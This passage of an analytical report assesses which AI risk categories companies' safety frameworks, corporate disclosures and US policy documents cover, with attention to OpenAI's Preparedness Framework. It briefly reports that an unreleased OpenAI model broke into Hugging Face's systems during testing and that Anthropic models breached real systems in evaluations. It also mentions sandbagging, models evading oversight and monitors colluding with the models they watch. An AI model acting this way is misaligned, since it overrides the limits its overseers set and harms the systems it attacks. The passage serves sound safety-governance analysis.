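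Coggins and colleagues acknowledge that the research in this clause would make OpenAI more willing to release dangerous models. They see it as evidence that developers will compete to lower their safety standards unless governments regulate them. OpenAI would answer that the conditions are meant to prevent such a race. But the last condition is relative, so the least careful competitor would in effect set the minimum. Overall risk must also not have meaningfully increased, but OpenAI itself would judge whether it had.

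The label "requests some research" also fits poorly. OpenAI commits to checking facts about a competitor and estimating the effect of weaker safeguards, but it does not propose to study how competition between developers makes AI less safe, which is the subject of 6.4. A rater could argue that the clause is an example of the risk in 6.4 and deserves no credit.

### The two ratings without notes

Coggins and colleagues explain the other four ratings in notes, but not those for 7.1 and 7.3. The 7.1 rating is probably based on OpenAI's research categories, four of which concern models that might escape control. But OpenAI does more than research in this area. Before it uses a model with High cyber capabilities on a large scale inside the company, it requires safeguards against misalignment, meaning the possibility that the model acts against its developers' intentions. It also lists evidence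 it might accept, such as signs that people and other AI systems can reliably detect and stop harmful actions.

The mapping leaves this out because Coggins and colleagues were looking for evaluation and research, not safeguards. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, an independent review posted online, gives these passages more weight. The reviewer thought the new version covered misalignment inside the company much better than the old one, which had a single sentence on it. But the reviewer found the proposed safeguards inadequate and concluded that the document "isn't much of a commitment", because OpenAI does not specify how sure it must be that the safeguards work.

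The rating for 7.3, lack of capability or robustness, is harder to explain because none of the research categories is about that risk. The closest is sandbagging, but sandbagging makes test results misleading, and the model may be perfectly capable.

### Findings about release and control

The rest of the paper concerns what OpenAI does after it evaluates a model. Version 2 dropped the "low" and "medium" capability levels, which OpenAI said had played no practical part in its work. Coggins and colleagues read this as encouraging the release of models with "Medium" capabilities for severe harm without extra safeguards, and note that OpenAI had released its o1 model after rating it "Medium" for biological and chemical risks and for persuasion. "Encourages" seems too strong for the removal of a label, and OpenAI maintained that even its most advanced models were not yet capable enough to pose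 severe risks in areas like biology or cybersecurity. The finding about who makes the decisions is better supported. An internal Safety Advisory Group recommends safeguards, but the chief executive, or someone he designates, can reject its advice or decide without it. The board can reverse a decision, and its Safety and Security Committee oversees the process. Coggins and colleagues doubt that this oversight is independent because they say the chief executive co-leads the committee. However, they cite OpenAI's May 2024 announcement of the committee, and Sam Altman, the chief executive, left it that September.

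### Limits of the study

Coggins and colleagues analysed one document from one company, and they describe the study as a proof of concept. The mapping therefore can't show whether OpenAI's coverage is narrower than other developers'. They also left out OpenAI's other policies, including the rules on political uses that replaced the persuasion category. They conclude that the public can't rely on AI developers to regulate themselves, which goes well beyond what a study of one framework can establish, though they also cite other research to support it.

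Alexander Saeri, the paper's second author, worked on the repository and knows its subdomain definitions as well as anyone, which should have made the mapping more faithful to them. He also has an interest in the repository being used. The paper lists his affiliation with MIT FutureTech, and the authors declare no competing interests. They don't report how many of them did the mapping or whether anyone checked it independently, so readers can't tell how often two raters would have agreed on borderline cases such as subdomain 6.5.

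The authors do not appear to have revised the paper since September 2025, although OpenAI's policies have changed since then.

### Has OpenAI replaced version 2?

OpenAI apparently had not published a replacement by the end of November 2026, though it had announced a rewrite. In May 2026, OpenAI (2026) added a second framework explaining how it meets California's law on frontier AI and the European Union's code of practice. The company described the Preparedness Framework as still "the foundation" of its approach to the most serious risks.

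OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* is broader than the Preparedness Framework. It covers four kinds of risk: cyberattacks; chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; harmful manipulation; and loss of control. Its threshold is also much lower than the Preparedness Framework's threshold of severe harm. It includes risks that a model will materially contribute to more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in damage in a single incident.

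Manipulation of public opinion returned to OpenAI's published frameworks 13 months after the company had removed persuasion, but OpenAI calls its work on manipulation "exploratory" and sets no capability levels for it. The company thinks that monitoring released models may work better against manipulation than testing them beforehand. It sets three levels for loss of control, based on how independently a model can work and how well it can evade detection, but calls most of these exploratory too. A rater who applied Coggins and colleagues' rule to both documents could reasonably raise 7.1 from research to evaluation. The case for raising 4.1, which covers influence campaigns, would be weaker because OpenAI has no settled way to evaluate that risk.

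In version 2 of the Preparedness Framework, OpenAI wrote that it expected to update the document before any of its models reached a Critical threshold. In July 2026, one of its unreleased models broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Soon afterwards, OpenAI found early evidence that another model, Astra, might have reached the Critical threshold for cybersecurity. In *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), published on 18 August, OpenAI promised to "evolve" the framework and admitted that it needed a broader approach. Axios reported in *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) that a rewrite was under way and that most of the existing document dated from 2023.

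OpenAI reached the threshold before it published the update. On 1 September, OpenAI's *Path to Astra* named Astra the company's first Critical model, and its link for the Preparedness Framework led to the announcement of version 2. The company was still using the framework's levels in November, when it also rated GPT-6 Cyber, a model for finding and exploiting security flaws, Critical, according to CNA's *OpenAI launches GPT-6 Cyber with 'Critical' cybersecurity rating*.

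These events show that a high rating in the mapping can reveal little about a company's precautions. Cyberattacks belong to subdomain 4.2, where OpenAI had earned the best rating that Coggins and colleagues gave. The model attacked Hugging Face during testing, and OpenAI then set out to fix weaknesses in how it ran its tests and training. For example, it had not been monitoring every run in which a model could use tools, and it had to isolate its research systems more thoroughly from the internet. A rater who asks only whether a company calls for evaluation won't notice such problems.

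OpenAI's response is also relevant to the claim that its framework guarantees nothing. For two weeks, the company paused one kind of training on its latest models intended for release, and it kept its largest planned training run on hold for longer. So it did slow down as a model approached one of its thresholds, at some disadvantage to itself. But it chose which work to stop and when to resume, which is the discretion that Coggins and colleagues had criticised.

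OpenAI has since added more internal checks. Its *Managing frontier AI risk* (18 November 2026) describes a safety review that a model must pass before it moves from research to employee use, and again before release. The Safety Advisory Group and the board's committee still have a role, but OpenAI writes only that they "may" review and oversee these decisions.

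## Who else has used the repository to rate companies or policies?

Coggins and colleagues scored one policy from one company. The repository's own team has applied the same 24 subdomains to the public documents of 200 large companies and to about 1,000 laws and other policy documents. Neither of the team's projects is very informative about safety frameworks, because the company set omits OpenAI and Anthropic and the policy set consists mostly of American government documents.

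### How the team rated 200 companies

The team first called its work on companies the AI Risk Index. The MIT AI Risk Initiative now lists an Organizational AI Risk Review, which assesses how companies and other organisations respond to AI risks. *Unmitigated?* (Saeri, Graham and colleagues, 2026) appears to report the review's main results, since the team and the method match.

They ranked companies by stock market value on 15 December 2025, took the 100 largest, and drew another 100 at random from those ranked 101 to 1,000. In their estimates for the 1,000 largest companies, each randomly drawn company counts as nine. The sample includes Alphabet, Meta and Alibaba but leaves out companies without publicly traded shares, such as OpenAI, Anthropic and DeepSeek.

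For every company, the team collected the latest annual report and searched the website for documents about AI risks or the company's governance of AI. A human reviewer, helped by a language model's recommendations, decided which of nearly 14,000 search results to keep. Of the 539 documents in the final set, 41% are annual reports. The rest include sustainability reports, statements of AI principles and corporate policies. In June 2026, the team emailed the companies to ask whether anything was missing or wrong. The emails reached 173 companies, and 16 replied.

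A safety framework would meet the team's criteria for inclusion, but a company gets credit for a risk if any of its included documents acknowledges it, so the results describe those documents taken together. The study excludes model cards, the reports that developers publish about individual models. Developers often describe their tests for dangerous behaviour there, so the study may understate how many risks they discuss in public.

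A program searched the documents for 165 terms related to AI and its risks and extracted the surrounding text, producing 7,085 passages. GPT-5.2, a language model from OpenAI, then judged whether each passage acknowledged a risk and, if so, which of the 24 risks it was. A company acknowledges a risk if it recognises that the risk exists or is relevant, even if it doesn't say what it will do about it. This rule is far more generous than the one Coggins and colleagues used, which required a call for evaluation.

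Labelling a passage still takes judgement. In one of the team's examples, Intel warns that people can manipulate language models into spreading misinformation, phishing emails or "social engineering attacks". The team labelled that sentence 4.3 (fraud and manipulation), but another coder might reasonably have added 4.1 (disinformation campaigns).

To check the model, people coded a sample of 500 passages. The model agreed with people somewhat better than people agreed with each other on whether a passage acknowledged any risk. The team measured agreement with Cohen's kappa, where 0 means agreement no better than chance and 1 means perfect agreement. The model scored between 0.64 and 0.88 against individual people, while pairs of people scored between 0.43 and 0.72.

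To measure how well two coders agreed on the risks in a passage, the team divided the number of labels they shared by the number of different labels they used between them. If one coder labels a passage "privacy" and the other labels it "privacy" and "fraud", the score is 0.5. Pairs of people averaged between 0.48 and 0.64, so even people who read the same short passage disagreed on a large share of the labels. The model averaged between 0.51 and 0.76 when compared with people.

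A person then reviewed the evidence for each company and risk before the team decided the result. The reviewer could consult the original documents but worked mainly from the model's classifications, so the review was probably better at removing credit given by mistake than at finding risks the model had missed.

### What the companies acknowledged

Of the 100 largest companies, 32 acknowledged none of the 24 risks, and the average across all 100 was 2.9. Among the 1,000 largest, Saeri and colleagues estimate that 62% acknowledged none, with a margin of error of about eight percentage points.

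The table shows the share of the 100 largest companies that acknowledged each risk. For comparison, the last column repeats the share of the repository's source documents that mention that risk.

| Subdomain | 100 largest companies | Source documents |
|---|---|---|
| 1.1 Discrimination | 41% | 63% |
| 4.2 Cyberattacks and weapons | 35% | 60% |
| 4.3 Fraud and scams | 29% | 37% |
| 2.1 Loss of privacy | 26% | 56% |
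| 6.3 Devaluation of human effort | 25% | 32% |
| 7.4 Lack of transparency | 19% | 30% |
| 7.3 Lack of capability or robustness | 18% | 56% |
| 3.1 False information | 16% | 37% |
| 6.6 Environmental harm | 16% | 38% |
| 2.2 AI security vulnerabilities | 15% | 34% |
| 4.1 Disinformation and surveillance | 12% | 51% |
| 1.2 Toxic content | 9% | 33% |
| 6.5 Governance failure | 7% | 27% |
| 5.1 Overreliance and unsafe use | 6% | 33% |
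| 1.3 Unequal performance | 4% | 16% |
| 5.2 Loss of human agency | 4% | 34% |
| 7.2 Dangerous capabilities | 4% | 26% |
| 6.2 Inequality and unemployment | 3% | 44% |
| 7.1 AI pursuing its own goals | 2% | 49% |
| 7.6 Multi-agent risks | 1% | 7% |
| 3.2 Loss of consensus reality | 0% | 16% |
| 6.1 Power centralization | 0% | 41% |
| 6.4 Competitive dynamics | 0% | 21% |
| 7.5 AI welfare | 0% | 3% |

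The two columns should differ somewhat, because the team chose the source documents for their breadth and a bank's annual report has another purpose. But the gaps are uneven, and they are widest for inequality, the concentration of power and AI systems that pursue their own goals. Saeri and colleagues cite earlier research on corporate disclosure that fits these results. It found that companies tend to report risks to their own finances and neglect harm to the public. Discrimination can bring lawsuits and fraud can cost a bank money, but a company that gains power from AI has little reason to list this as a risk.

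The figure for 4.2 probably reflects cyberattacks much more than weapons, since almost any company can be hacked. In *A Global Perspective on AI Incident Management*, slides prepared for the US standards agency NIST while the review was still under way, MIT FutureTech director Neil Thompson gave an example of how the team matched passages to risks. The passage warns that bad actors can use AI to carry out more, and more effective, scams and phishing. A company that writes this about criminals and a developer that tests whether its model can help make a virus could both get credit for 4.2, although these are very different dangers.

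Thompson's slides show how companies were responding to the risks that experts considered most severe. The experts were the more than 270 participants in the team's Delphi study, a survey in which people answer the same questions over several rounds. Of the experts' top three risks, 35 of the 100 largest companies acknowledged cyberattacks and weapons, four acknowledged dangerous capabilities, and none acknowledged competitive dynamics. Across all the risks the team compared, how severe the experts considered a risk had no clear relationship to how many companies acknowledged it.

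Companies were more likely to acknowledge a risk if the experts had rated their industry as more vulnerable to it, by about 7 percentage points for each extra point on a five-point scale. Even so, companies in industries rated "extremely vulnerable" to a risk left it out 77% of the time. Companies whose role made them more responsible for a risk, in the experts' view, were no more likely to acknowledge it.

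The slides called a passage like the one on scams a company's "response" to a risk, while the published study uses the more accurate word "acknowledgement". The team had tried to record what companies did about each risk, and found that 71 of the 100 largest reported taking some action. But companies rarely said which risk an action addressed, so the team could not rate their responses to individual risks.

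### What this adds about AI developers

Thirteen of the 100 largest companies develop general-purpose AI models. They acknowledged 8.1 risks on average, almost the same as the average source document, though the number varied widely between companies. Comparing OpenAI's 3 with that average would be unfair to OpenAI, because Saeri and colleagues read everything relevant they could find from each company and accepted a simple acknowledgement.

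Eleven of the 13 developers acknowledged discrimination, but only two acknowledged that AI systems might pursue their own goals. Safety frameworks tend to have the opposite emphasis. Bengio and colleagues report that only a minority of them cover risks such as large-scale unlawful discrimination, while several developers added sections on misalignment in 2025. A rater who read only a developer's corporate reports could therefore find different gaps from one who read only its safety framework. A statement that a company "ignores" a risk could be wrong, since the company may discuss it in a document that the rater didn't count.

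The team wrote that it may have missed some documents and that companies may have published new ones since it collected the set. Commonwealth Bank of Australia paid for the work and reviewed its design, and some organisations that fund MIT FutureTech are in the sample. The team states that no funder influenced the data or findings, and it has published the data and code so others can check the ratings.

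*Are Companies Taking AI Risks Seriously?* (2025) examines a narrower set of company documents, the 10-K annual reports that companies listed in the United States file with the Securities and Exchange Commission. It uses the repository's subdomains to sort the societal risks mentioned in them. Filing a false or incomplete 10-K can lead to fines or lawsuits, so companies have more reason to be careful in these forms than in a voluntary statement of principles. Saeri and colleagues summarise the main result as a growing number of companies disclosing AI risks, mostly legal and competitive risks to the company itself.

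### How a language model rated laws and policies

The team has also applied the 24 subdomains to AGORA, the AI Governance and Regulatory Archive. Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) maintains this collection of laws, standards and other documents about AI. It includes most US federal laws and regulations on AI enacted or proposed since 2020.

A language model read each document and scored its coverage of each subdomain from 1 to 3. *Mapping U.S. Federal AI Governance Against Sector Vulnerability* (2026), which later used these scores to study US federal policy, describes the scale. A score of 1 means the document does not mention the subdomain. To count as "good coverage", a document needs clear and specific references to the subdomain, with at least several sentences of description. One passing mention would not be enough, though it could be for a company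 in the study of corporate documents. The model also recorded which industries each document covers.

CSET's *Mapping the AI Governance Landscape* describes how the team tested its method on six documents before rating the whole collection. The team compared five language models with six human reviewers and chose Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5, which then classified more than 950 documents. CSET's summary does not give the level of agreement between the model and the reviewers. The test was also small, with only 144 subdomain ratings per reviewer. A rare subject such as AI welfare may not have come up in any of the six documents, so the test is weak evidence of how reliably the model finds such subjects.

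In the pilot, the most covered subdomains were governance failure, security vulnerabilities in AI systems, and lack of transparency. The MIT AI Risk Initiative has since published rankings based on about 1,000 documents, which put security vulnerabilities first:

| Most covered in AGORA | Least covered in AGORA |
|---|---|
| 2.2 AI system security vulnerabilities and attacks | 7.5 AI welfare and rights |
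| 6.5 Governance failure | 7.6 Multi-agent risks |
| 7.3 Lack of capability or robustness | 6.3 Economic and cultural devaluation of human effort |
| 2.1 Compromise of privacy | 6.1 Power centralization and unfair distribution of benefits |
| 7.4 Lack of transparency or interpretability | 6.6 Environmental harm |

The team suggests that lawmakers may write more about subjects, such as privacy and security, for which they already have legal concepts and technical tools. It also warns that the model tends to give too much credit to governance language. The high ranking of governance failure is therefore doubtful, because nearly every law sets up some form of oversight, and a model could easily misclassify that as a discussion of the risk that oversight will fail.

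Most of the documents behind the ranking come from the United States, and many are proposals that never became law. So the ranking mostly shows which risks American policymakers have written about, and it doesn't describe AI policy around the world either.

Companies and policymakers neglect some of the same risks. AI welfare, multi-agent risks and the concentration of power rank near the bottom for both. They differ on the devaluation of human effort, which is among the five risks that large companies acknowledge most and the five that AGORA covers least. Security vulnerabilities rank first in AGORA but tenth among the companies.

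For MIT AI Risk Initiative's *Mapping AI Risk Mitigations* (2025), the team used models from Anthropic and OpenAI to extract safety measures from 13 documents. The models missed some measures, merged others and occasionally invented some, so the team rechecked the documents by hand and corrected the database. Those models are older than Claude Sonnet 4.5, and extracting items from a document is a different task from scoring it. But checking all the AGORA ratings by hand would be a very large job, with about 1,000 documents and 24 scores for each. The team recommends using the scores only for broad patterns.

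### The Oxford comparison of safety frameworks

The MIT AI Risk Initiative mentions a comparative analysis of safety frameworks among the uses of its work. The most likely candidate is *Safety Frameworks and Standards*, a memo by Ziosi, Gealy and colleagues that the University of Oxford's AI governance initiative published in October 2025. It compares the safety frameworks of Anthropic, OpenAI, Microsoft, Google DeepMind and Meta with international standards for managing risk. The memo has 23 authors, including Peter Slattery, who led the repository paper, but it doesn't cite the repository or use its subdomains.

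The memo is still useful for judging what a safety framework leaves out, because it examines how a company decides which risks to include. The standards it uses, such as ISO 31000, describe a process for finding risks rather than listing the ones an organisation should manage. That process includes looking at where harm could come from, whom it could affect, and how reliable the available information is. Ziosi and colleagues found that safety frameworks usually start from a fixed list of catastrophic risks and say little about how the company chose them.

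Some companies do explain what qualifies. OpenAI requires a risk to be plausible, measurable, severe, "net new", and either immediate or irreversible. A risk is "net new" if existing tools without frontier AI could not currently produce the same harm, for example at the same scale or cost, or when used by the same attacker. Meta has similar criteria and describes workshops with outside experts to find new threats. Ziosi and colleagues recommend that future standards require developers to set out such criteria and explain how they will notice risks that nobody has listed yet.

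Rating companies against the standards could give a different result from a coverage count. Suppose one company's framework includes three risks and carefully explains why it left out the others, while a second company's framework names ten risks and gives no explanation. The second company would have the higher coverage count, but the first would be closer to what the standards ask for.

Ziosi and colleagues also found that companies rarely connect their thresholds to the probability of harm. Aviation regulators, by contrast, accept less than one catastrophic failure per billion flight hours. AI developers usually describe a dangerous capability without saying how likely it is to cause a disaster or how severe that disaster would be, so it is unclear whether a company's thresholds for cyberattacks and biological weapons represent the same level of risk.

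Ziosi and colleagues found the standards abstract, slow to change and written with older kinds of AI in mind. Safety frameworks had useful features that the standards lacked, such as early warning signs that trigger more thorough testing. The memo gives no scores. They say they chose the five companies because the companies' frameworks were among the most established, not because they were good or bad.

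### No full comparison of companies' frameworks

No published study appears to score several companies' safety frameworks on all 24 subdomains. Coggins and colleagues' mapping of OpenAI's framework comes closest.

Other researchers have compared companies differently. Stelling and colleagues judged the range of risks in twelve safety frameworks against four broad areas. According to Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026), the Future of Life Institute grades nine companies on 37 indicators of safety. It relies on policies, research and news reports as well as safety frameworks. Saeri and colleagues' study uses all 24 of the repository's subdomains and covers 200 companies, but its results combine every kind of document a company publishes.

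This limits what anyone can say about frontier developers in general. Bengio and colleagues report that most safety frameworks cover weapons, cyberattacks and models that act on their own, so most developers would probably get credit for subdomains 4.2 and 7.2. For many other subdomains, such as privacy or overreliance, there is no count across companies. OpenAI may not be typical either. METR notes that NVIDIA's and Cohere's frameworks emphasise risks in particular areas of use instead of focusing solely on catastrophes, so a rater might credit them with subdomains that OpenAI leaves out.

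The missing study would need only 288 judgements (12 frameworks across 24 subdomains), compared with 4,800 in the study of 200 companies. Agreeing on a counting rule and finishing before the companies revised their documents would be harder. Thompson's slides list frontier developers among the groups the team would like to add to its review, and Saeri and colleagues also suggest this for future research.

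## Which subdomains do safety frameworks rarely address?

No published count covers every company, so the results below come from reading the safety frameworks against the repository's definitions. Another reader could reasonably place some subdomains differently. A company gets credit for a subdomain if it names the risk as one that it will assess or guard against.

METR compared twelve companies' frameworks in December 2025, and Anthropic, Google and OpenAI have published new documents since then. This section therefore uses version 3.4 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), in force since 8 July, and version 3.1 of Google's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026), published on 17 April. For OpenAI, it uses version 2 of the Preparedness Framework (April 2025) and the Frontier Governance Framework (May 2026). For the other nine companies, it uses the versions METR compared, such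 as version 1 of Microsoft's framework, from February 2025. Some of those versions may be out of date, since companies such as Meta and xAI have revised their frameworks.

| How companies treat the risk | Subdomains |
|---|---|
| All or nearly all manage it | 4.2 Cyberattacks and weapons; 7.2 Dangerous capabilities |
| Five of the twelve address it | 7.1 AI pursuing its own goals |
| A few address it, often only in part or as research | 1.1 Discrimination; 1.2 Toxic content; 4.1 Disinformation and surveillance; 4.3 Fraud and scams; 6.1 Power centralization; 6.4 Competitive dynamics; 6.5 Governance failure; 7.3 Lack of capability or robustness; 7.6 Multi-agent risks |
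| It appears mainly through safeguards against other risks | 2.2 AI security vulnerabilities; 7.4 Lack of transparency |
| None manages it | 1.3 Unequal performance; 2.1 Loss of privacy; 3.1 False information; 3.2 Loss of consensus reality; 5.1 Overreliance; 5.2 Loss of human agency; 6.2 Inequality and unemployment; 6.3 Devaluation of human effort; 6.6 Environmental harm; 7.5 AI welfare |

### Discrimination and toxicity

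Only NVIDIA and Cohere treat discrimination as a risk to manage. METR lists "Unlawful discrimination at-scale" among NVIDIA's risks, and Cohere's list includes "outputs that result in an illegal discriminatory outcome". Both companies limit themselves to discrimination that breaks the law, which would include a hiring tool that turns away qualified women. Subdomain 1.1 also covers an image generator that draws every engineer as a man, which the companies' wording probably excludes.

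Cohere is the only company whose framework covers any part of subdomain 1.2 (exposure to toxic content), because it names child sexual exploitation as a form of malicious use. No company mentions 1.3 (unequal performance across groups), so none of the twelve frameworks covers a model that works badly in less common languages.

NVIDIA and Cohere include these risks partly because they didn't begin, as most developers do, with a short list of possible disasters. NVIDIA's categories depend on "model capabilities, intended use case, and level of autonomy", in METR's summary, and discrimination is an obvious worry once a company asks what customers will use a model for. But the two companies that name discrimination promise less than most of the others about what they would do. Neither sets capability thresholds, and Cohere states no conditions under which it would halt a release or stop development.

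Google's and Cohere's lists of risk areas would each cover four subdomains, giving the companies the same coverage count, but the lists share only 4.2. Google's other three are manipulation (4.1), AI pursuing its own goals (7.1) and dangerous capabilities (7.2). Cohere's are discrimination (1.1), illegal content (1.2) and insecure code (7.3).

### Privacy and security

No company lists loss of privacy as a threat. Privacy appears in Anthropic's policy only as one reason the company might redact parts of its public reports.

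Security is harder to judge because companies write about it at length. In METR's comparison, only Naver's framework lacks measures to prevent the theft of a model's weights. Google gives the most useful detail, using a scale from the research organisation RAND on which higher levels defend against stronger attackers. It recommends an enhanced version of level 2 for models that could greatly help with weapons, cyberattacks or manipulation, level 3 for a model that has substantially sped up AI development, and level 4 for one that could do the work of any of its AI research teams.

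Google protects the weights because a thief could strip out the safeguards and then use the model for, say, a biological weapon, so this security mostly serves to prevent the harms in 4.2. Subdomain 2.2 is much wider than weight theft. It would also include an attacker who hides instructions in an email so that an AI assistant forwards the victim's files, and companies' frameworks give this kind of everyday attack little attention. Coggins and colleagues gave OpenAI no credit for 2.2, although OpenAI requires security controls for models that reach its High threshold. Their choice is defensible, since they were looking for evaluations of the risk itself.

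### Misinformation

No framework covers either subdomain in this domain. xAI comes closest to 3.1 with a benchmark called MASK, which compares a model's answer to a neutral question with its answer when someone presses it to lie. xAI's rule for release, as quoted by METR, is a dishonesty rate below "1 out of 2", so a model could lie in 49% of the test cases and still pass. The test fits 7.1 better, because xAI uses it to look for models that might escape control, while 3.1 is about models that mislead people by accident.

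Companies whose safety frameworks address manipulation touch on subdomain 3.2, the loss of a shared understanding of the facts, but they focus on deliberate campaigns, so a gradual loss that nobody intended would not count.

### Malicious use

Every company gets credit for subdomain 4.2 (cyberattacks, weapon development or use, and mass harm). Eleven of the twelve frameworks that METR compared name biological weapons. Cohere's doesn't, but it gets credit for naming malware. Naver's gives weapons as its example of misuse and doesn't list cyberattacks.

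Anthropic's coverage of 4.2 has become narrower. Version 2.2 of its policy had thresholds for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, and it named cyber operations as a capability that needed "significant investigation". The policy now has four thresholds, two for chemical and biological weapons, one for misaligned AI, and one for automated research. Cyberattacks, nuclear weapons and radiological weapons no longer have their own entries.

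The missing cyber entry stands out because Anthropic has reported that its own models breached real-world systems during evaluations, according to Free Press Journal's *OpenAI To Rewrite Preparedness Framework, Pauses Frontier RL Training*. Anthropic may still assess cyber risks, since it treats its listed threats as a minimum for the regular Risk Reports it now publishes. But a rater who reads only the policy would credit Anthropic with covering subdomain 4.2 without noticing that the policy no longer lists cyberattacks.

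Three companies address part of subdomain 4.1. NVIDIA lists "Persuasion and Manipulation", and OpenAI covers manipulation in its newer framework. Google has a manipulation threshold for models that could "systematically and substantially change beliefs and behavior" in high-stakes situations, causing severe harm. A Google DeepMind representative said the company tests for this partly with "human participant studies" (Axios, *Google AI risk document spotlights risk of models resisting shutdown*, 2025).

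Google still calls its manipulation threshold exploratory and warns that it may change substantially. It recommends lighter security for manipulation than for automated research, because manipulation causes harm more slowly and society has ways to resist it. None of the three companies names a risk area that covers surveillance, such as a government using AI to track its critics, although surveillance is another large part of subdomain 4.1.

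Meta is the only company that lists fraud (4.3). It files the risk under cybersecurity, where one of its three bad outcomes is "widespread economic damage" from scams. METR quotes Meta's scenario of a model that runs "pig butchering" schemes from start to finish, befriending someone online over weeks or months before taking their money. To meet Meta's threshold, the model must do this for much less than criminals now pay on the black market. The threshold is therefore aimed at large-scale automation, and a voice-cloning call to a single family would not meet it.

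Law is likely to add manipulation to the risks that frameworks usually cover. The European Union's code of practice names four systemic risks that signatories must consider: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; loss of control; cyber offence; and harmful manipulation. Signatories must define measurable risk tiers for each systemic risk they identify. OpenAI's Frontier Governance Framework has tiers for the same four. A framework written to satisfy the code would normally count as covering subdomains 4.1, 4.2, 7.1 and 7.2. The code's four risks would give a company little reason to add discrimination, privacy, overreliance or jobs.

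### Human-computer interaction

None of the twelve companies manages overreliance (5.1) or loss of human agency (5.2). Some of them use similar words for a different danger.

xAI, for instance, says it may test for sycophancy, a model's habit of flattering users and telling them what they want to hear. A sycophantic chatbot could well make people trust it too much. But METR shows that xAI includes the test among those for loss of control, and the only release threshold that xAI had set in that area was for dishonesty. A lenient rater might still give xAI credit for 5.1.

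Anthropic's threshold for AI systems that are "highly relied on" addresses the risk that such a system could sabotage the people who depend on it, for example by interfering with how a company trains its next model. The threshold does not address overreliance, because it would not apply to a perfectly loyal system whose users had stopped thinking for themselves. Similarly, Google's threshold for models that might undermine human control concerns models that evade oversight, whereas subdomain 5.2 (loss of human agency and autonomy) includes people who willingly hand over important decisions.

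### Socioeconomic and environmental harms

Companies come close to the subject of jobs when they measure dangerous progress by how many of their own staff a model could replace. Anthropic's threshold for automated research is met if its models could "fully substitute for our entire set of Research Scientists and Research Engineers" at no more than about five times the cost. Google asks whether a model could fully automate the work of any team that improves its AI, at a cost similar to that of the people. Amazon's threshold, which METR quotes, also includes the phrase "replacing human researchers".

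Reaching these thresholds would mean mass job losses among AI researchers, but the companies worry that if models did the research, AI could improve faster than anyone could make it safe. None of the three companies discusses what would happen to the researchers, or to workers elsewhere, so none gets credit for subdomain 6.2. The devaluation of creative work (6.3) and environmental harm (6.6) don't appear at all. Anthropic mentions energy, but as a field of research that AI might transform.

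Anthropic deserves partial credit for subdomain 6.1, the concentration of power. It warns that automated research could cause "rapid disruptions to the global balance of power", and it recommends that developers at this stage restrict what their own staff can do with a model, "up to and including the company's CEO". However, its evaluations cover only AI research, and the restriction on insiders is one of the industry-wide recommendations that Anthropic does not promise to follow alone.

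Competition between developers (6.4) comes up more often, usually as a reason to keep promises flexible, as in OpenAI's clause on loosening safeguards. Similarly, when Google decides whether it has reduced a model's risk enough, it may consider whether other public models have the same abilities and weaker protection. If they do, Google reasons, its own release adds little risk. Stelling and colleagues warn that measuring risk against competitors "could enable collective weakening of standards over time".

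Anthropic goes further than either company in treating competition as a risk to manage. An appendix to its policy sets out what it will do in three situations:

- If Anthropic has a highly capable model and clear evidence that no competitor will soon have one, it will delay development and release as needed until it can argue strongly that the risk is contained.
- If it has strong evidence that all the competitors at that level can show they have contained catastrophic risk, it will match or exceed their precautions, and delay until it can.
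- If one competitor adopts a clearly better safeguard at a reasonable cost, it will make a significant effort to match it, but won't necessarily delay.

Each promise depends on what Anthropic knows about its competitors, and the company admits that it often won't know enough to tell which situation applies. Still, Anthropic commits to act on competitive pressure, while OpenAI's clause makes no such commitment. A rater who credited OpenAI with subdomain 6.4 would have to credit Anthropic too.

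The frameworks make a few passing references to governance failure (6.5). Google warns that models which speed up AI research could reduce "society's overall ability to manage AI risks", which closely resembles the OpenAI passage that Coggins and colleagues credited. Anthropic argues that third parties should govern all frontier developers and decide whose safety arguments are good enough. As with the laws in AGORA, proposing or setting up oversight counts toward 6.5 only if the text mentions that the oversight might fail.

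### AI system safety

Nearly all the companies' frameworks count as covering subdomain 7.2, because it includes the ability to help make weapons or attack computer systems. Cohere's may not, because it mostly describes harmful outputs and malicious users. Six of the twelve frameworks in METR's comparison (Anthropic's, OpenAI's, Google's, Magic's, Microsoft's and Amazon's) also list automated AI research as a threat. Meta's considers it only as something that could make other capabilities more dangerous.

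To rate coverage of subdomain 7.1, a rater has to separate what a model is inclined to do from what it can do. Magic has a threshold for a model that could support itself through cybercrime and copy itself without limit, but the test assumes that someone has prompted the model to do so. This threshold and Microsoft's levels for advanced autonomy therefore concern dangerous capabilities. Five companies address misaligned behaviour: Anthropic, Google, OpenAI, xAI and Naver. OpenAI's coverage is mostly limited to research and exploratory levels.

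Google has strengthened its commitments on misalignment. Version 3.0 of its framework included two "illustrative" levels for models that can work out their situation and evade oversight. In version 3.1, Google replaced them with one level and promised regular assessments of any model that reaches it, including the risks from Google's own internal use. This is one of its new "tracked capability levels", which capture harm that is significant but less than severe. Google has introduced them for misalignment and for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, so its framework now covers less severe harm from risks it already managed, but no new risks.

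Frameworks rarely address subdomain 7.3, lack of capability or robustness, because their thresholds are based on what a model is able to do. Under Google's rules, a model that reaches none of the thresholds "will be deemed to pose an acceptable level of risk". But 7.3 covers harm caused by a model's weakness, such as a medical chatbot recommending the wrong dose. Companies do write about robustness, but they mean how well their safeguards hold up against someone trying to get round them. Cohere is again the exception, since its harmful outputs include "insecure code generation", where the model does a job badly and leaves the user exposed.

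Companies treat transparency (7.4), like security, as a means of managing other risks. Anthropic plans to use interpretability research, which studies a model's internal workings, when it checks how its models behave. Google may monitor a model's written reasoning. Neither company lists the inability to explain a model's answers as a risk in itself.

Only OpenAI clearly refers to multi-agent risks (7.6). It wants to research whether a model might undermine its safeguards by "colluding with oversight models". Developers increasingly use one AI system to monitor another, and this would fail if the two cooperated. Such collusion is a narrow part of the subdomain. No company mentions AI welfare (7.5).

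### Why companies leave risks out

Most companies limit their frameworks to severe or catastrophic harm, which excludes many subdomains. Companies sometimes give a more specific reason for leaving out a subdomain, and sometimes readers can infer one.

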